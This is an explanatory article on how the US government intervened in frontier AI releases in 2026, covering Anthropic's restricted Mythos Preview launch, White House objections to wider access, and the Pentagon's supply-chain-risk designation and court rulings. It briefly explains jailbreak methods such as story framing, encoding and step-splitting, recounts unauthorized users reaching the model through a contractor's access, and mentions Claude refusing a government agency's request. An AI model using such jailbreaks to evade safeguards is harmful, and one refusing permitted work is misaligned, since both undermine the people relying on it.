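# US government intervention in the release of frontier AI models

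## How frontier models reach users, and what federal policy was before April 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies build such models, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. For years, each company decided when to release a model and who could use it. In 2026 the US government began taking part in those decisions. Officials objected informally to one company's plans for wider access, barred a supplier from federal purchasing, set up a voluntary review of models before release, issued an export-control order against models already on sale, and asked developers to launch new models in stages. How much each step could achieve depended heavily on how the model reached its users.

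### Forms of release

The core of a language model is its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A developer can publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep them on servers and let users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which connects a customer's own software to the model.

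| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who downloads them |
| General availability (hosted) | Any paying customer or member of the public | The developer and its cloud partners |
| Limited preview | A small, named group, with general availability to follow | The developer and its cloud partners |
| Trusted partners only | Organisations that the developer, the government or both have chosen | The developer and its cloud partners |
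| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The developer |

Developers may use a model internally before they announce it. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

A company can end hosted access to a model in minutes. Each request goes to a server that checks the customer's account, runs the model and returns the result, while the weights stay on the server. Once the company cancels an account's credentials or stops the server from answering for a given model, the next request fails. It can cut off one customer, all customers, or those in one country, to the extent that it knows where they are. A cloud company that also sells the model has to switch off its own service. Users keep any output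 they have already received, such as a list of software flaws.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because copies remain on machines that the developer does not own and cannot find. Users can also train the model further, weakening its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and run it without the developer's filters. A government that wants a hosted model taken off the market can go to one company and its cloud partners, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

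### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

Developers of hosted models train them to refuse harmful requests, and many add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as potentially harmful. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A user might place the request in a story, encode it, or split it into steps that each look innocent. How serious a newly reported jailbreak is depends a good deal on whether it is universal, meaning it unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, or narrow, meaning it unblocks a single task.

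Classifiers are hard to apply to cybersecurity because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. Anthropic classes requests such as developing computer worms as prohibited use, because it expects almost no legitimate customers to make them. Writing exploits, the programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, counts as high-risk dual use. Searching for flaws counts as ordinary dual use because so many people do it for good reasons. In generally available models with strong cyber skills, the company planned to block all prohibited uses and many or most requests to write exploits. Stricter blocking stops more attackers but also more people who are trying to fix software.

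### Federal policy from 2023 to early 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", which meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples was a model that could power cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which comes close to describing the model Anthropic announced two and a half years later. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as a classifier.

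Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence, to direct the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from developers of models in this category. Developers had to disclose their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. None of these provisions required developers to get permission before releasing a model.

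Commerce then began turning the reporting duty into a standing regulation through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. BIS ran a pilot survey and announced its plan in September 2024, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, and BIS would then have sent them follow-up questions.

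President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), whose statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy but does not mention AI. The 2015 national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which Biden had invoked for the order's cloud provisions, stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Executive Order 14409, by which Trump created a voluntary pre-release review in June 2026, contains tasks similar to some in the 2023 order.

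Five days before the revocation, BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced AI chips and, according to the law firm Steptoe, the first export controls on model weights. According to the rule's abstract in the Federal Register, the weights control applied only to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights. Akin Gump pointed out in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* that the control did not cover weights freely available to the public. The rule would therefore have affected developers that wanted, for example, to send a closed model's weights to a data centre abroad, but not open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall.

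BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations.

A year later, Commerce had still not rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, to review the legal status of the 2025 press release. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May 2026, the GAO decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect, which Commerce had not done. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect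 on that date, and that exporters who disregarded it faced some risk because the limitation period is five years. In April 2026, a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models was therefore still in the regulations, but Commerce had told its staff not to enforce it.

The government also gained access to frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. After the 2023 order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to major new models before and after public release for joint research and testing, and allowed it to suggest improvements to the developers. Later that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary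 Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers could still decline to sign an agreement, and CAISI had no power to delay a launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. The model was general-purpose but especially strong in computer security. It could find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's own developers, and in many cases write working exploits for them with little or no human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for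 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to search overnight for flaws that would let them run their own code on another machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

Much of this rested on the company's word. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched at launch, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some findings, which would let outsiders confirm later that it had those findings in April. Britain's AI Security Institute provided some independent support. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could take over a simulated, weakly defended corporate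 network from start to finish, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzers have. Fuzzers are programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes, and although attackers adopted them too, they are now a standard means of securing open-source code. In the short term, however, attackers with the same model could exploit a flaw before its maintainers write a patch and users install it. Anthropic wanted a limited release to let defenders start securing the most important systems before models of similar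 ability became widely available, which it expected to happen before long.

No rule required the company to do this, including its own. A footnote to the system card states that the decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. The company's overall assessment under that policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the launch a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, named one precedent for withholding a new model from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, though OpenAI published a smaller version at the outset.

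Selected defenders got the model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms restricted all of them to cybersecurity work, such as scanning their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ended, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

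The weights stayed on servers, and partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud platform. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026) advertised access through one such platform. Although it was called a "preview", this was a release to trusted partners only, because Anthropic did not plan to make this particular model generally available. Classifiers monitored partners' use but did not block it, so that partners could do legitimate work that a public version would refuse. The company intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and eventually to offer Mythos-class models at scale. In October 2026 it began moving Glasswing's members into a broader scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

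Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and government organisations were among its outside testers. But the company presented the restriction as its own decision, based on its own tests, and no published federal rule prevented it from adding American partners whenever it chose.

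## Informal objections: the White House and wider access to Mythos Preview

In late April 2026 Anthropic proposed giving Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more companies and organisations, which would have raised the total from about 50 to about 120. Trump administration officials told the company they opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported the opposition on 29 April, in an article the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. That night an administration official anonymously confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) for *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*. Neither report mentions an order, a licence requirement or a written decision.

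According to the Journal, the White House took part in the rollout because of the model's national-security risks, and its talks with Anthropic were meant to address them. The government also wanted to use the model. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described active discussions about deploying it in federal agencies while the administration was trying to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Treasury and other agencies wanted to join the access list, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So the administration was negotiating its own access when it objected to Anthropic's plan to admit other users.

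An informal objection works without any legal process. The company tells officials what it intends to do, they say they would rather it did not, and it holds back because it expects defiance to do it more harm than delay. This method suits a model released only to a named list of organisations, because each new customer is a separate decision and an organisation that has never had access loses nothing it was using. With a generally available model, officials would have to ask the company to take a product away from paying customers, and the public would notice.

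Some coverage overstated what the White House did. The Decoder's headline was *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, but the original reporting supports only the claim that the White House opposed wider access.

### The risk of leaks and misuse

Officials cited security concerns to Anthropic, according to several people who spoke to the Journal. The newspaper did not report the specific risks that worried the officials. A recipient could misuse the model, or someone else could gain access through a recipient's careless employee, contractor or poorly protected system.

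Officials could point to a recent case of unauthorized access. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Bloomberg's source, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration, said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity had spread further.

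The group's method was simple. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model, helped by information about the company's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group used a hosted model without authorisation, and nobody in these accounts claimed that they had copied the weights.

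David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access already, and that each addition made a leak more likely. That is a reasonable argument against adding 70 organisations at once, but the April incident only partly supports it. The intruders came in through a vendor's systems on the first day, when the list of partners was shortest, so refusing new partners would not have kept them out. The incident is better evidence for stricter checks on everyone who handles the model, including Anthropic's own suppliers, than for any particular limit on the number of partners.

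### The government's share of computing capacity

Some White House officials also reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many more organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was among the model's users, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Every request to a hosted model occupies specialised chips while they process it, and scanning a large body of code takes many requests. If demand exceeds capacity, the developer has to slow its responses, cap usage or turn customers away.

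This reason is less well sourced than the security one. The Journal attributed it to one person, who described what some officials thought, and the newspaper did not report that anyone had raised it with Anthropic. It also reported that White House AI advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, had speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason for the original limited release. Anthropic had recently signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, but it would take time to come online.

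Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*). In the statement as Axios printed it, the spokesperson did not deny that officials had objected.

Neither side published figures for capacity or use, so outsiders could not check who was right. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic was considering a new round of fundraising partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that capacity was at least a concern for the future. But Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations in June, more than twice the number it had proposed in April. That makes a severe shortage in April less likely but does not rule one out, because new hardware may have arrived by June. The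 June recipients also had to meet security requirements before they could start, which would have spread out the load.

The two concerns call for different remedies. Officials worried about leaks can ask for vetting, monitoring and the removal of risky recipients, and they would have the same worry even if no federal agency used the model. Officials worried about capacity want to protect the government's own access, as any large customer might. They could secure it by contract, since AI companies can give certain users priority, and the Journal mentioned the government as an example. Keeping other customers out is a much blunter way to do this, and it delays organisations that want to find flaws in their own software. About 50 companies and organisations kept their access throughout, so The Next Web overstated the case when it wrote that the government had "apparently sought to monopolise"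 the model's capabilities.

### How the access list grew

Two weeks after the objection, US Treasury Secretary Bessent met officials of Japan's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank, in Japan on 12 May to discuss access to Mythos. The American side signalled that it would "positively consider" granting them access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) relayed a firmer report from the Nikkei newspaper that Bessent had probably told the banks they would get the model, which would make them the first Japanese companies to do so. A person with direct knowledge expected this to take about two weeks, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Some American banks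 already had access, and Anthropic hoped to add European and British ones.

On 22 May, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said Bessent had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and companies access. The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) again put the wait at two weeks. Japanese banks and ministers were learning about access from the US Treasury, although Anthropic owned the model and would have to supply it.

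A White House official told the Washington Post that Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, and that officials had reviewed and approved it. The Post's report of 15 June, which also appeared in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, places this "several weeks" earlier. That probably means May, before President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review. If the account is right, the White House had moved within weeks from objecting to one proposal to exercising something close to prior approval, still without a published rule.

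Anthropic announced the enlarged list on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). About 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join the original 50 or so, after "several weeks of close collaboration" with groups that included the US government. Many of the new organisations came from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Others were vendors whose code many organisations and governments depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

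It did not name the newcomers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among their countries. The Korean members were SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각*.

The administration's opposition did not last long. Within five weeks of the Journal's report, Anthropic had announced a larger expansion than the one officials had opposed. It is hard to say how much delay the objection caused, because Anthropic may have spent some of that time on vetting and preparation it would have done anyway.

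The agreement over the larger list soon broke down. According to officials cited by the Post, Anthropic disclosed that roughly 50 more entities already had access, then took days to identify them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this account, telling the Post that Anthropic had not withheld a partner's name and had shared it with national-security partners.

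The numbers are hard to reconcile. Adding 50 to 111 gives about 160, close to the 150 newcomers Anthropic announced, so the officials the Post cited may have been describing the June expansion. But 111 is also close to the total of 120 that Anthropic had proposed in April, so the list may have included the original partners.

Wired identified the Korean company as SK Telecom. Accounts differ on how it lost access. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* says the White House "ordered" the revocation, while The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* says it "told" Anthropic to cut the company off. According to the extract from Wired in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, the White House "asked", Anthropic complied immediately, and the formal export-control demand that followed on 12 June did not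 mention the company. On the available evidence, officials had SK Telecom's access removed through an informal request.

They did not publish their grounds. SK Telecom told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the claim of a link to China was entirely untrue. The Decoder pointed to the wider SK Group's business interests in China and to the stake the group held in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that all three Korean carriers were understood to have Huawei equipment in their fixed-line networks. None of this shows that anyone in China used Mythos through SK Telecom. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the administration suspected a China-linked group had accessed the model. Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was or how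 it had gained access.

### Why a company might comply

Anthropic wanted the administration's help with the Pentagon's blacklisting, which it was fighting in two court cases. In the same week as the objection, the White House was consulting companies on an executive action that might let agencies work around the designation. Anthropic could have lost that help, along with future federal business, if it had ignored officials' objection to 70 new customers. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives the agency negotiating the deal a huge amount of power. She was speaking of the Pentagon dispute, but a company hoping to sell to the government has the same reason to accommodate officials' wishes about its other customers.

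Officials could also turn their requests into orders. The Post reported that the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency pushed for export controls after the dispute over the additional recipients, while others in the administration urged caution. The person close to Anthropic said that the administration first threatened such controls on 12 June. But a company with good lawyers could have known in April, without being threatened, that the government might have this power.

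Anthropic may also have complied without much pressure. It had argued that the model was too dangerous for general release, and it was still investigating the unauthorised access when officials objected. Dismissing a security concern then would have undercut that argument. Officials may also have known things about particular recipients that the company did not. The delay did little harm to Anthropic, though it did more to the organisations waiting for access.

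*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If so, the blacklisting cannot be the whole explanation.

The exchange was private, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight each motive had. It is fairly certain that officials objected, because the Journal and Bloomberg each had sources for it and Anthropic's statement did not contradict them. It is less clear who objected and on whose authority. Officials who spoke to the Post said colleagues had spent months fighting one another over Mythos, so "the White House" may have had more than one position in April. Those officials spoke in June, when they had an export-control order to defend, and the person close to Anthropic had the opposite interest.

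Neither side has published the April proposal or the names of the 70 organisations. Outsiders cannot check how many of the organisations were on the June list, whether officials turned any down, or what flaws they might have found in their own systems if they had received the model in April.

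## Federal purchasing bans: Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

When White House officials objected to wider access to Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic was already in court over the government's use of its purchasing power to restrict the company's models. On 27 February President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Neither step took Claude away from private customers, whereas Commerce's June export-control order took two newer models away from them.

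When a purchasing ban takes effect, an agency cancels its subscription or blocks the model on its network, and its staff lose access. The agency can also write the ban into its agreements with suppliers, so that a company building software for the Pentagon has to keep the model out of that work. Some suppliers will stop using the model in their other work too, because running two AI systems costs money. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about dealing with it, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

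### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The usage policy for these models was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it obtained a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

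That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

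Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude could carry it out reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It defended the surveillance prohibition by arguing that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

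Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the military may use AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. A commander has good reason to reject that arrangement. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a mission-critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control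 over lawful military uses.

Michael has also described the terms more broadly. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic barred weapons development and battlefield management, which would make Claude useless to much of the defence industry, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record of the negotiations contains only the two prohibitions.

The government's argument is a strong reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but it is a weaker explanation for what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered agencies to stop using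 Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later.

### What the designation barred

Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such an order, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it by late August.

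The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. It rested on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Congress described | An adversary may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | A person may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
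| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for its national-security systems | Remove a supplier's products from its systems and bar contractors from using them in Pentagon work |
| Latest ruling | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The Justice Department read the section 3252 designation narrowly in court. Its lawyers said defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial and other federal work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

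Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the law blog Notice & Comment describes it as rarely used. Contractors whose agreements include the Act's clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon directs them to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects case-by-case disputes over whether these requirements cover administrative work outside the contract itself (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

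### Who lost Claude, and what replaced it

Civilian agencies acted fastest. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed in the first week of March. The Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

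Lin suspended both directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, so the legal bar on civilian use lasted about four weeks. Her injunction did not require anyone to resume using Claude. The court record is much clearer about when agencies stopped using it than about when, or whether, each resumed.

The Pentagon took longer, giving its components 180 days from a memorandum of 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. In the meantime, the military used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reported, citing Bloomberg, that a government lawyer said in August the Pentagon intended to finish the removal by 30 September. In November, Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities"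 or "supply chain activities", which did not rule out other uses. Most military users therefore seem to have lost access gradually over about seven months.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal covering classified systems as the department broke with Anthropic. It is unclear how many of Claude's tasks OpenAI's models took over. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

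The terms of OpenAI's Pentagon contracts complicate the government's argument. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that summary is accurate, the Pentagon accepted written limits close to the two it had rejected from Anthropic. The terms may differ in their exact wording, or in who decides whether a particular use is prohibited. OpenAI also wrote that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

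### A security risk whose products agencies wanted

Critics of the designation point out that the government kept seeking Anthropic's products while calling the company dangerous. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Two days before Anthropic learned of the designation, Michael had called the company a "hostile party" in a memo.

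Mythos made the contradiction more obvious. According to news reports cited in Lin's August order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA were deploying the model in April. The Office of Management and Budget was setting up protocols so that other agencies could use it. In late April the White House was drafting guidance that might let agencies get around the designation. By then Lin's injunction had suspended Trump's order to civilian agencies, so the guidance would probably have reassured them more than it changed their legal position.

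In a CNBC interview in May, Michael answered that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities. This argument has some merit, since a department can distrust a supplier's model in a weapons system and still use another of that supplier's models to search code for flaws, where staff can check each result before acting on it. But that distinction would support a ban on particular military uses, whereas Trump's order covered every federal agency, including many with no part in national security. Lin also noted that the government had submitted no evidence explaining why it would work on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

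### The court cases

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March and separately asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the section 4713 designation. On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Anthropic was likely to win and was suffering irreparable harm. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued, though it agreed that a quick decision was needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

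On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for protected speech. Hegseth had publicly condemned Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael's memo attributed the rise in the company's risk level partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not accept that the contract dispute alone would have led to such sweeping measures, since the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years while granting it high-level clearances.

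She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A response might have corrected a basic error by Michael, who had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to the company's undisputed evidence, it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. Government lawyers dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

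Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert sabotage, which has little in common with openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered less intrusive measures, and Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment that the rules assigned to the under secretary for intelligence. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

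A week later Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. He was right, because Lin's decision did not affect the section 4713 designation.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised national-security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. But the majority read section 4713 as covering anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, regardless of motive. Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply altered updates,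 and Claude had sometimes refused government requests. One known refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve it.

The majority found the matter urgent enough to excuse the lack of advance process, because the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found no causal link between that speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks.

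The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the wording differs, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the separate case. Their findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile, because both concerned the same dispute and designations made on the same day. Michael's references to the press give Lin's account considerable support. The best evidence for the majority's account is that Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI safety for years but lost its government work only after refusing the contract terms.

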